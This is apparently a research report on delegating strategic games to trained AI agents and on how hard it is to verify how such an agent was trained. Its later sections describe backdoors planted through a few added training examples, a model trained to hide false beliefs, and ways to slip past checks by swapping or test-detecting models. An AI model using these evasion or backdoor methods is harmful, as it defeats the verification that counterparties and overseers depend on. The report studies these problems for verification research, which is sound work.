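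The example also differs from the game between A and B because the tough contract contains a threat, while a reciprocating agent carries a promise. If the threat works, the delegate never has to carry it out, so Player 2 would gain nothing by secretly removing it. But A loses one point every time B trusts the promise and A's agent keeps it, so A gains by secretly leaving it out. Koçkesen and Ok's main result concerns outcomes that are already Nash equilibria when the principals play in person, and B does not cooperate in any such equilibrium here. Hidden training can therefore make a threat effective, but it can't make this promise believable in a single encounter.

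### When the rival can see almost everything

Real inspections fall somewhere between full visibility and none. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of error destroys the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs (the leader's comes first):

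| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is C, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better with S, because the follower then also prefers S (getting 2 rather than 1) and the leader gets 5. Economists call a player in this position a Stackelberg leader.

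Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S, because a follower who is certain of S will treat any report of C as a mistake and play S anyway, so the leader can switch to C and earn 6. The only equilibrium without randomising has the leader playing C and earning 4, with the follower playing C whatever the report. The same is true if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

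van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. With a small error rate ε, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and after a report of C plays S with probability

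(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

At ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 99% and about 49%. After a report of C, it is equally likely that the leader played C (0.01 × 0.99) and that the leader played S but the report was wrong (0.99 × 0.01), so the follower is indifferent and willing to randomise. The leader earns about 4.99 from either move, almost the full 5. Because the leader sometimes plays C, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate. In a third equilibrium, the leader hardly ever plays S.

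Theory alone doesn't determine which of the three equilibria people will play, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on economics students in Berlin. The students faced a new opponent in every round and drew numbered chips to decide whether a report would be false. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 of 11 leaders played S at the end. Followers mostly believed the report, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. After a report of S, followers played C in only 16 of 212 cases, although they would always do so in Bagwell's equilibrium.

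The experiment is good evidence that small errors in observation don't make commitment worthless in practice. But its players had two options each and knew the exact error rate, and the theoretical results are less reassuring for richer games. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation survives small errors, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* identifies a class of games where this fails and where the value of committing depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range. Principals also often choose from continuous ranges, such as when they set w.

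The rival may also have to spend something to observe a commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard models of competition even a small cost of observing the leader's move reduces payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe it. A follower who already expects the leader to keep a commitment won't spend anything to check it. Commitment regains its value, according to the paper, if players are less than fully rational.

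In the game between A and B, random checks can solve this problem. Suppose B loses 0.05 points each time it runs a perfect check of A's agent. In one equilibrium, B checks half the time and cooperates unless it finds a selfish agent, while A trains a selfish agent with probability 5%. A selfish agent then earns 0 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −1, which is no better than a reciprocating agent earns. B averages −1.1, compared with −2 from mutual defection.

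### When selection chooses the preferences

Economists have also modelled which preferences would survive if no principal chose them. In these models, preferences guide behaviour, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, an agent may enjoy cooperating, but agents like it become more common only if they earn more than others. A similar process would occur if companies copied whatever training had been profitable.

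*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares populations whose members can see each other's preferences with those whose members can't. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual cooperation. When they are hidden, it must be a Nash equilibrium, which means mutual defection. For outcomes in which no one randomises, these conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible, except that a small chance of seeing them can upset an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if they were always hidden.

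In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators can spread even if they recognise each other only some of the time. Suppose everyone in a population defects and earns −2, and a few newcomers arrive who cooperate only when they recognise one of their own, which happens with probability p. Against the rest, the newcomers also earn −2. Against each other, each cooperates with probability p, and cooperating takes one point from the player and gives its partner two. Each therefore earns −2 − p + 2p = −2 + p on average, so the newcomers do better than the rest and spread whenever p is above zero. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* traces this strategy, known as the "secret handshake", to Robson's 1990 work.

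Protecting cooperation takes much better recognition. Suppose everyone cooperates except with players they recognise as selfish. A selfish newcomer earns −2 if the other player recognises it, which happens with probability p, and 0 if not, for an average of −2p. The cooperators earn −1, so the newcomer does worse than they do only if p is above one half. Below that level, neither universal cooperation nor universal defection is stable.

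These results depend on what else agents can do. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that earlier models exclude agents committed to an action whatever they believe about the other player. When such agents are included, preferences that take others into account are no longer the only stable strategy. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents choose whom they play with. Two classes of preferences then support efficient play and protect the agents who hold them from exploitation, but only one keeps its advantage when information is incomplete. That class combines a concern for efficiency with favouritism towards the agent's own group.

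### What changes when the delegate is a trained agent

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) treat the design of AI agents as a game between the people the agents serve and show that its equilibria can harm everyone. A principal who secretly chooses an agent's reward faces the same temptation as one who secretly writes a contract.

Even a sincere attempt to train a cooperative agent can produce a selfish one, as Piche and colleagues found. This makes training less dependable than a contract in one respect, but it can also help. Suppose that A's attempts to train a reciprocating agent fail a quarter of the time, and that B can test the finished agent with 99% accuracy. Even if B is certain that A tried honestly, a bad test result means there is about a 97% chance that the agent is selfish. B therefore acts on the result, and Bagwell's argument no longer applies. A averages about −1.25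 by trying honestly and −1.98 by training selfishly. This works only if B tests the agent itself, because checking the reward would miss a failed run.

Retraining an agent is like renegotiating a contract. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose contracts with their managers are visible and can be renegotiated before play starts. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the possible equilibria then include the one with the highest joint profit. But in that model everyone learns the final contracts before the managers compete. If a principal secretly retrains its agent after an inspection, the rival does not see the final training, so Katz's case of hidden contracts applies instead.

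Repeated play makes it less necessary for the rival to see the contract. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) write that whether hidden delegation can help depends on factors including the possibility of repetition, the chance of being observed, and whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions. In the game between A and B, suppose that after each round there is a probability γ of another, and that B stops cooperating for good once A's agent betrays it. Betrayal earns A 0 now and −2 in every later round, while reciprocating earns −1 in every round. If γ is above one half, reciprocating is better even for a selfish principal whose agent's training nobody can inspect.

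B also gets evidence about A's agent from earlier rounds. In Bagwell's model, neither player controls how often the reports are wrong, but here A's principal can influence what B sees, for example by training an agent that reciprocates when little is at stake and defects on a large deal.

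## What does a party gain by hiding or misstating its agent's training?

A principal that falsely promises to train with w = 1 gains a point in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its rival believes the promise. Subtler deceptions become possible when agents keep learning during play, because a principal can profit by influencing what its rival's agent learns. Honesty is also risky, because revealing exactly how an agent learns may show a rival how to exploit it.

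### Regret

Theorists usually study these incentives with agents that minimise regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing one fixed action in every round, given what the other side actually did. If A played a₁, a₂ and so on for T rounds while B played b₁, b₂ and so on, A's regret is

R = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where u is A's payoff. A learning rule is no-regret if R/T shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the other side does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains a standard example called exponential weights (or multiplicative weights). It makes an action exponentially more likely the more that action would have earned so far. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / T), which is about 0.02 for three actions and 10,000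 rounds.

This guarantee appeals to a principal that distrusts its rival, because it holds however the rival trained its agent. But no-regret agents can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B cooperate for 100 rounds. A earns −100, and would have earned 0 by defecting against the same 100 moves, so its regret is 100. The calculation leaves out any retaliation by B. Since each round of cooperation adds one point of regret whatever B does, a no-regret agent must end up defecting almost all the time.

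Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it measures how much more the agent would have earned by replacing that action with another in every round where it was chosen, and then sums the amounts. A no-swap-regret rule brings this total, divided by T, towards zero. Hartline describes a method for turning any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one, so a principal can meet the stricter standard.

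### Misinforming one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask what people should tell the learning agents that act for them. Each user enters private information, such as a production cost, and the agent minimises regret as if it were true, but the users' payoffs depend on the true values. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of entries a meta-game. In this report's terms, the user is the principal, and the entry determines the reward that the agent learns from.

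Their main example is a market in which two firms choose how much to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit really costs 1/2 to make, so firm 1's profit is

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − 1/2)

and firm 2's is the same with the quantities exchanged. The firms tell their agents that the cost is x₁ and x₂. Any two no-regret agents will then, on average, settle at

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

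q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

If both firms enter the true cost, each agent produces 1/6. The price is 2/3, which leaves a margin of 1/6 per unit, and each firm earns 1/36.

Now suppose firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8. The agent overestimates the profit on each unit and produces 1/4. The price falls, and firm 2's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8. The price is then 5/8, so the true margin is 1/8. Firm 1 earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, more than before, because its extra sales outweigh the smaller margin. Firm 2's profit falls to 1/64.

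Firm 2 can do the same. Setting the derivative of firm 1's true profit to zero gives its best entry:

x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4

This is 3/8 when firm 2 enters 1/2. The two firms are best replies to each other only when both enter 2/5. Each then produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each earns 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50. The profits for the two entries, in units of 1/900, are as follows (firm 1's comes first):

| | Firm 2 enters 1/2 | Firm 2 enters 2/5 |
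|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters 1/2** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Firm 1 enters 2/5** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which honesty is the cooperative move. Firm 1's false entry works even if firm 2 never learns of it, because firm 2's agent reacts to firm 1's output round after round. In a single encounter, a hidden contract can't influence a rival. The quantity 1/4 is what a Stackelberg leader would choose in this market, so the false entry gives firm 1 the leader's profit without any announcement.

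A promise to train on true profits would be hard to check, because an inspector who examined firm 1's training would find the number 3/8 but could not tell from it that the real cost was 1/2. The firms could instead agree on the number to enter, which an inspector could check. But they would then earn more by agreeing to overstate the cost than by agreeing to enter it truthfully. If both entered 5/8, each would produce 1/8 and earn 1/32. Customers, who do best when both firms understate the cost to their agents, would pay 3/4, the price a monopolist would charge.

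Some firms would refuse a mutual promise of honesty. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. If both enter their true costs, firm 1 earns about 0.111. If firm 1 enters 0.2 instead, its agent produces so much that firm 2's agent stops producing, and firm 1 earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in markets of this kind, neither firm gains from the equilibrium in which they enter false costs if both stay in business, but a firm that drives the other out can gain.

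### When false information helps both sides

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, misinforming the agents leads to cooperation. These are A's payoffs:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **A plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

If A plays top, B gets 3 from left and 4 from right, but if A plays bottom, B does one point better with left. Bottom is A's dominant action, so with honest information A's agent learns to play it, B's agent learns to reply with left, and A gets 2. If A could commit to top, B would play right and A would get 3.

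A can get the same result by telling its agent that the outcome of top and left is worth 5 to A instead of 1. The agent then no longer has a dominant action. On average, it plays top half the time, B's agent plays left a quarter of the time, and A's true payoff is 3. B can then gain by telling its own agent that top and left is worth almost 4 to B instead of 3. If A also exaggerates further, the agents come close to playing top and right in every round, which gives A 3 and B 4, more than each would get if both gave their agents honest information.

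Requiring every agent's reward to match its principal's real interests would prevent this outcome. Whether misstatement does harm depends on the game. Kolumbus and Nisan also study games resembling matching pennies, in which the players' interests are opposed. In these games, either player can gain if it alone misinforms its agent, but when both do so in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

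A market designer can sometimes remove the incentive to mislead. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) considers repeated auctions in which an honest bid always earns strictly more than any other bid. Agents that use standard regret-minimising algorithms learn to bid the value they were given, and a principal's gain from giving its agent a false value shrinks towards zero. Nobody has to inspect the agents, but the designer must control the auction rules.

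### How a rival exploits a known learning rule

A principal that trains its agent honestly and sticks to one learning rule faces a different danger, because a rival that knows the rule can take advantage of it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a player, the optimiser, who knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner and knows the opponent's payoffs. Under mild conditions the optimiser can earn almost its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. It only has to play that strategy in every round and wait for the learner to find its best reply.

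Against some learners the optimiser can earn much more. A rule is mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose past total is clearly behind the best one. Exponential weights is mean-based, as are several other popular rules. Deng and colleagues give an example like this one, in which the optimiser's payoff comes first:

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
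| **Optimiser plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to playing bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the optimiser more than 0 on average.

Suppose instead that the optimiser plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always choose the action with the highest total so far. The totals that each action would have earned are these:

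| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays left for the first 550 rounds. It then switches to right and stays there, because middle does not make up its earlier losses until the end. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

The learner earns nothing in total, and the best fixed action would also have earned nothing, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because middle would have earned one more point in each of the 450 rounds it played right. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner would escape the trap by keeping a separate record for each action. After switching to right, it would start a new record, in which middle would look better almost at once. Deng and colleagues prove that no optimiser can earn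 appreciably more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

The two-stage plan works against every mean-based learner, so a rival that knew the payoffs would need to learn only which class of rule the agent used, not its parameters. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding that a seller can capture the entire gain from trade when the buyer's agent bids by a mean-based rule. The paper's main result, that finding the best strategy against a learner can be computationally intractable, gives limited protection, since a plan as simple as switching halfway may be profitable enough. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) shows how to convert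 any standard no-regret rule into one that resists such strategies in repeated auctions.

Even in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an informed opponent can make some profit. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies how much such an opponent can take from a learner that uses a common family of no-regret rules. The learner's regret bound keeps the amount small relative to the number of rounds.

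### Which learning rule is worth committing to?

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) analyzes a version of the learning game in which both principals announce an algorithm before play and commit to it. If both choose no-swap-regret rules, their agents end up, on average, in a correlated equilibrium, where neither could gain by swapping one of its actions for another. But a principal that switches to leading can get its Stackelberg value instead. The two rules are therefore in equilibrium only if the agents' joint play already gives each principal its full Stackelberg value.

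The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, because even a leader can't make a selfish learner cooperate. Both principals can safely announce no-swap-regret rules, which protect them from exploitation but don't produce cooperation, so both get −2.

Many other games don't meet the condition. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), at least one principal gains by abandoning its no-swap-regret rule. Zero-sum games are an important exception. Even in a game with a pure equilibrium, a principal can gain by abandoning the rule. The two-firm market has such an equilibrium, but firm 1 earns 1/32 as a leader and only 1/36 when both agents learn honestly.

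*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a principal that must commit to a learning algorithm without knowing its rival's payoffs. The rival sees the algorithm and responds as suits it best. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible rival and clearly better against some. In certain games, exponential weights and related rules are dominated, so a principal would have no reason to commit to them. No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret rule.

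The proof describes each algorithm by its menu, the set of average outcomes that a rival can bring about over a long game. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. This would simplify verification considerably, because a rival with proof that an agent uses one of these algorithms would gain almost nothing in the long run from knowing which one.

But many other algorithms are also undominated, and some may suit a particular rival better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract settings in which both sides gain when the learner uses an exploitable rule. A later paper, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently when the principal knows how likely each type of rival is. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of rival a suitable pattern of play and switches to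 a no-swap-regret rule if the rival departs from it.

With more than two players, a principal's safety again depends on how others train. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes several sellers whose pricing agents face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may still profit by varying its strategy over time. The paper constructs a set of rules that together remove this advantage, but only if all the sellers use them. Sellers who wanted this protection would therefore need assurance about their competitors' training, although each could still keep its own regret low if another seller defected. The rules also require the agents to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast alternative exists for games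 in general.

### What secrecy protects

The optimiser's plans above require it to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that look the same to the optimiser but differ in those payoffs. Whatever strategy the optimiser chooses, in one of the two games some no-regret rule keeps the optimiser's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. A no-regret learner can make some choices that lower its own payoff, as long as the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and these choices can stop the optimiser from working out the learner's payoffs.

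The rule in the proof depends on the optimiser's strategy, so the proof doesn't show that one secret rule defeats every optimiser. Zhang and colleagues also show that an optimiser can recover enough information about a learner's hidden payoffs if it knows more about how the learner updates. Their cases include a learner that has two actions and always moves towards a higher payoff, and one that uses a known type of gradient method with known step sizes. The optimiser experiments, infers the learner's payoffs from its reactions, and then uses them to steer the learner.

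An agent's learning rule also affects how quickly a rival can learn to lead it. Brown and colleagues construct games in which a rival can learn to lead any no-swap-regret learner in a manageable number of rounds, but learning to lead a particular mean-based learner takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. So an agent using the rule that best limits what a fully informed rival can take may also be easier for an uninformed rival to lead.

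### The incentives that verification must overcome

A verification scheme has to make lying unprofitable even after the other side has proved its honesty. In the market with equal costs, firm 1 gains 1/32 − 1/36 = 1/288 per round by misinforming its agent while firm 2 is honest. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine for each round of cheating has to exceed 10/288, or about 0.035, which is more than the 0.028 an honest firm earns per round. The scheme would also need evidence of each firm's true cost, or an agreed entry that makes the true cost irrelevant.

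A principal may also refuse to disclose anything. If its agent uses a mean-based rule, disclosing this makes it easier for a rival to exploit the agent. Proving that the agent uses a no-swap-regret rule is relatively safe, but also revealing its step sizes or reward could help the rival discover what the principal wants. Honest and dishonest principals may therefore both stay silent, so rivals can't treat silence as proof of bad faith. A scheme that proved only the class of the learning rule would give honest principals less reason to refuse.

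A principal that tells the truth at first may later want to change its agent. The optimiser that plays top for 500 rounds could pass any inspection of its behaviour up to that point, and it profits only after it switches. A Stackelberg leader has a similar incentive. Once firm 2's agent has settled on an output of 1/8, firm 1 can cut its own output from 1/4 to 3/16 and, until firm 2's agent adjusts, raise its profit from about 0.031 to 0.035. A proof that covers training only up to the start of play would not prevent either change.

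## What makes a training process hard to verify?

Suppose A's principal says it trained its agent with w = 1, and gives B the agent's final weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. B can run the agent and see what it does in any situation B thinks of. But to confirm the claim about training, B needs evidence of what happened earlier, on computers that A controls.

### Weights are a poor record of training

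In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any w above 1/2 makes cooperation dominant. Successful training with w = 0.6 and with w = 1 therefore produces the same policy, and B can't tell from the policy which reward A used. The difference could matter later in a game where cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 1.25. Cooperation is dominant there only if w is above 0.8, so an agent that kept training in that game with w = 0.6 would learn to defect.

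*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general, since even unlimited data about behaviour often fit several reward functions equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that this ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome in the case at hand. For example, if the agents will only play the Prisoner's Dilemma, B only needs to know that w is above 1/2. But rivals seldom know in advance every game their agents will play.

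Training data leave more of a trace, because language models tend to predict text they were trained on better than other text. A checker who suspects that a model trained on a particular document can therefore test for it. But the checker must already have a document in mind, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes such detection as known to be difficult.

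Training on different data can also have exactly the same effect. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each training step moves it towards the average of a few numbers. The numbers 1 and 3 change the model in the same way as 2 and 2. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if every step on one dataset has an exact match in another, and vice versa, the two datasets can produce the same models. Such matches are hard to find for real networks. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing methods of substituting data don't match the original steps closely enough, so a checker can easily detect the substitution.

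A cruder lie may work if the checker sets no rules about what counts as a valid training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a principal could claim that training started from the final weights.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, can be easier to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose probabilities fine-tuning has changed. Its test case was a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI reward models score answers, and then to hide them. The method found words such as "chocolate", which pointed to a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing it. The reward and the learning rule are the hardest things to recover from a model's weights. A clue like "chocolate" might expose a greedy objective, but it would hardly distinguish w = 0.6 from w = 1.

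### Honest reruns give different results

B could instead ask A for a full record of the training run, repeat the run and compare the weights. But two honest runs can end with different weights, because computers round the result of almost every operation to a limited number of digits.

On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the order of addition can change the answer. To calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, the machine rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. To calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it first gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

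Training a neural network involves a huge number of long sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that a graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers one after another. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), the units that multiply matrices on NVIDIA's GPUs also accumulate their results differently depending on the chip's design. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation for its neural network library does not guarantee exact reproducibility across designs. Many programs have a "deterministic" setting, but Donaghy and colleagues stress that it makes results repeatable only on the same machine.

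These differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If two runs' values for a weight differed by one part in ten million and the gap grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weight itself after about 1,600 steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier and fine-tuned a small language model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions, which for an agent might include whether to cooperate.

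In reinforcement learning, a tiny numerical difference between machines can immediately change the training data. Suppose A's agent has a 0.50001 probability of cooperating on one machine and 0.49999 on another, and it cooperates whenever a random number falls below that probability. If the number is 0.5, the agent cooperates on the first machine and defects on the second. Its partner then responds differently, so the two runs learn from different games from then on. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a further complication that arises because one program generates the model's actions and another calculates their probabilities for training. When the two programs' probabilities differ, the model trains on a slightly different objective from the one its designers specified.

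Chips also make occasional errors that nobody notices, and a single one looks just like deliberate tampering. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a very large run of ten million GPU-hours.

Machines can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so the same training run can give slightly different results on different machines. A checker who compares these runs must tolerate some mismatch, and a false record could pass if its mismatch is small enough. Engineers can remove the rounding differences by making every machine add in the same order, but this slows training considerably. The problem is worst for claims about the learning rule, because a checker tests them by repeating the rule's updates. A commitment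 to the final policy avoids the problem, because two parties can compare copies of a weight file digit by digit.

### Training against other agents

Agents that learn by playing games produce their training data as they play. Choi and colleagues guard against false records by requiring a principal to fix its dataset before training starts. They say this doesn't work for reinforcement learning or for models that train together, because nobody knows the data in advance.

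A useful record would have to include the environment, the program that runs the game and assigns rewards. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a language model, compares environments to the datasets used in other kinds of training, and the model's developers version them separately from the training software. A record without the environment could badly mislead B. For instance, if A's environment fined agents for defecting, A's agent might have learned to cooperate only because of the fine.

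The record must cover training partners too. For example, to repeat Piche and colleagues' training against older copies of an agent, a checker would need all those copies and the order in which the agent met them. If the partner learns during training, its policy changes with every update, so a run with 1,000 updates involves 1,000 versions of the partner. The checker needs either all of them or everything required to recreate them. If another company owns the partner, A may have no right to share any of this.

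Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what a record of reinforcement learning for language models would need: the random seeds, the model's outputs, the frozen reference model that training keeps the trained model close to, and the reward. If another trained model supplies the reward, that model's training needs a record too. They recommend starting with rewards that follow a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. A weighted sum of two payoffs from a known game is also a fixed rule, but in a real negotiation a checker would also have to examine where A got its figures for B's payoff. Most of these difficulties concern the data, which in this setting can't be separated from the partners and environments that produced them.

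### Evidence and secrecy

Choi and colleagues' checks require a principal to disclose its training data, weights and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts these among the AI industry's most sensitive information. It adds that international verification has historically been politically acceptable only if it didn't leak security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between AI and cryptographic technology, calls the conflict between transparency and privacy an open problem.

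A rival can also use the same information to gain an advantage in the interaction itself. If Schelling's house buyer sends an AI agent whose reward is $20,000 minus the price, a seller who sees proof of that reward learns the most the buyer would pay. Showing the seller the agent's weights could hurt the buyer just as much, because the seller could practise against a copy until it found the most profitable approach. Training data are mainly a commercial secret, but the reward and the final policy are also strategic secrets, so rivals have the most reason to withhold those two.

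### Training that nobody declared

A training record can omit steps even if every step it lists is accurate. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model for 18,000 steps and saved its weights every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They then simulated a principal that secretly adds data to one segment.

Choi and colleagues' least compute-intensive test looks for signs that the model has recently memorised the declared data. It didn't detect undeclared text added to a segment of the training, even when the additions made up 50% of the segment, because the model had also trained on the declared data and the checker didn't know what other text to look for. The altered segment did show an unusually large change in the weights, and repeating it confirmed that it had been altered. But Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition to a few segments would escape their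 tests. If nothing looks unusual and the checker can repeat only two of the 18 segments, chosen at random, it has a one in nine chance of finding a single altered segment.

Donaghy and colleagues note that adding a few data points to the training data can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. For example, a negotiating agent might break an agreement when its owner's messages contain a certain phrase.

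Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, aim to expose such additions with an unbroken chain of records from a known starting state to the final weights. But even a perfect chain covers only that one model, and A could train another agent on other computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an adversary could hide even a large training run by splitting it among several small data centres.

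*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking indirectly for secret training runs by matching every publicly available model to a verified run. If they all match, a significant secret run is unlikely. This would help less between companies, because a negotiating agent may never become public, and training it to be greedy may take very little computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals only with large-scale computing for a similar reason. Its methods could support a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, since a small amount of computing could be enough to break the stricter rule. It is therefore especially hard to prove that training data left something out, for example that an agent never practised deceiving its partners.

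### The agent that plays may not be the one that was checked

After B has verified an agent, A can fine-tune a copy with w = 0 and have the copy play instead. B could test the agent again, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a dishonest party might recognise a test from its wording or network address and respond with a different model. B needs evidence, during play, of which weights are producing the moves. Allen and colleagues describe certificates showing that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Such certificates can rule out a substituted model, but they don't establish that the input was true.

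In the earlier game, B's agent moves first and A's agent copies the move. Even if A trained its agent honestly and B verified the weights, A can cheat by altering the message that reports B's move. B's agent cooperates, but A's agent reads "defect" and copies that. A gets 0 instead of −1 and B gets −3, though everything A proved about its training and weights is still true. B could prevent this by signing its moves and demanding proof that A's agent received the signed version. But A's agent may also rely on information that B can't sign, such as A's production costs.

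With a language model, A may not need to falsify anything. An agent that shares fairly under one prompt might bargain ruthlessly if its principal adds an instruction to get the best price by any means. The weights are the same in both cases, so a commitment to a final policy should also cover the prompt and any other software that affects the agent's choices.

These difficulties mainly undermine claims about the final policy. If the agent keeps learning during play, claims about its reward and learning rule are also hard to verify, because A could change what the agent learns from without changing the weights that B checked.

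### A new game

B may be unable to predict what A's agent will do even if B knows exactly how A trained it and that this agent will play with accurate inputs.

If A trained its agent with w = 1 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only against partners that always cooperated, the agent might have learned either to always cooperate or to play tit-for-tat. Both policies cooperate in every round against those partners and earn the same reward, so neither the reward nor the data favours one over the other. If B's agent then defects for ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates loses 30 points and B loses nothing, while a tit-for-tat agent loses 21 and B loses 18.

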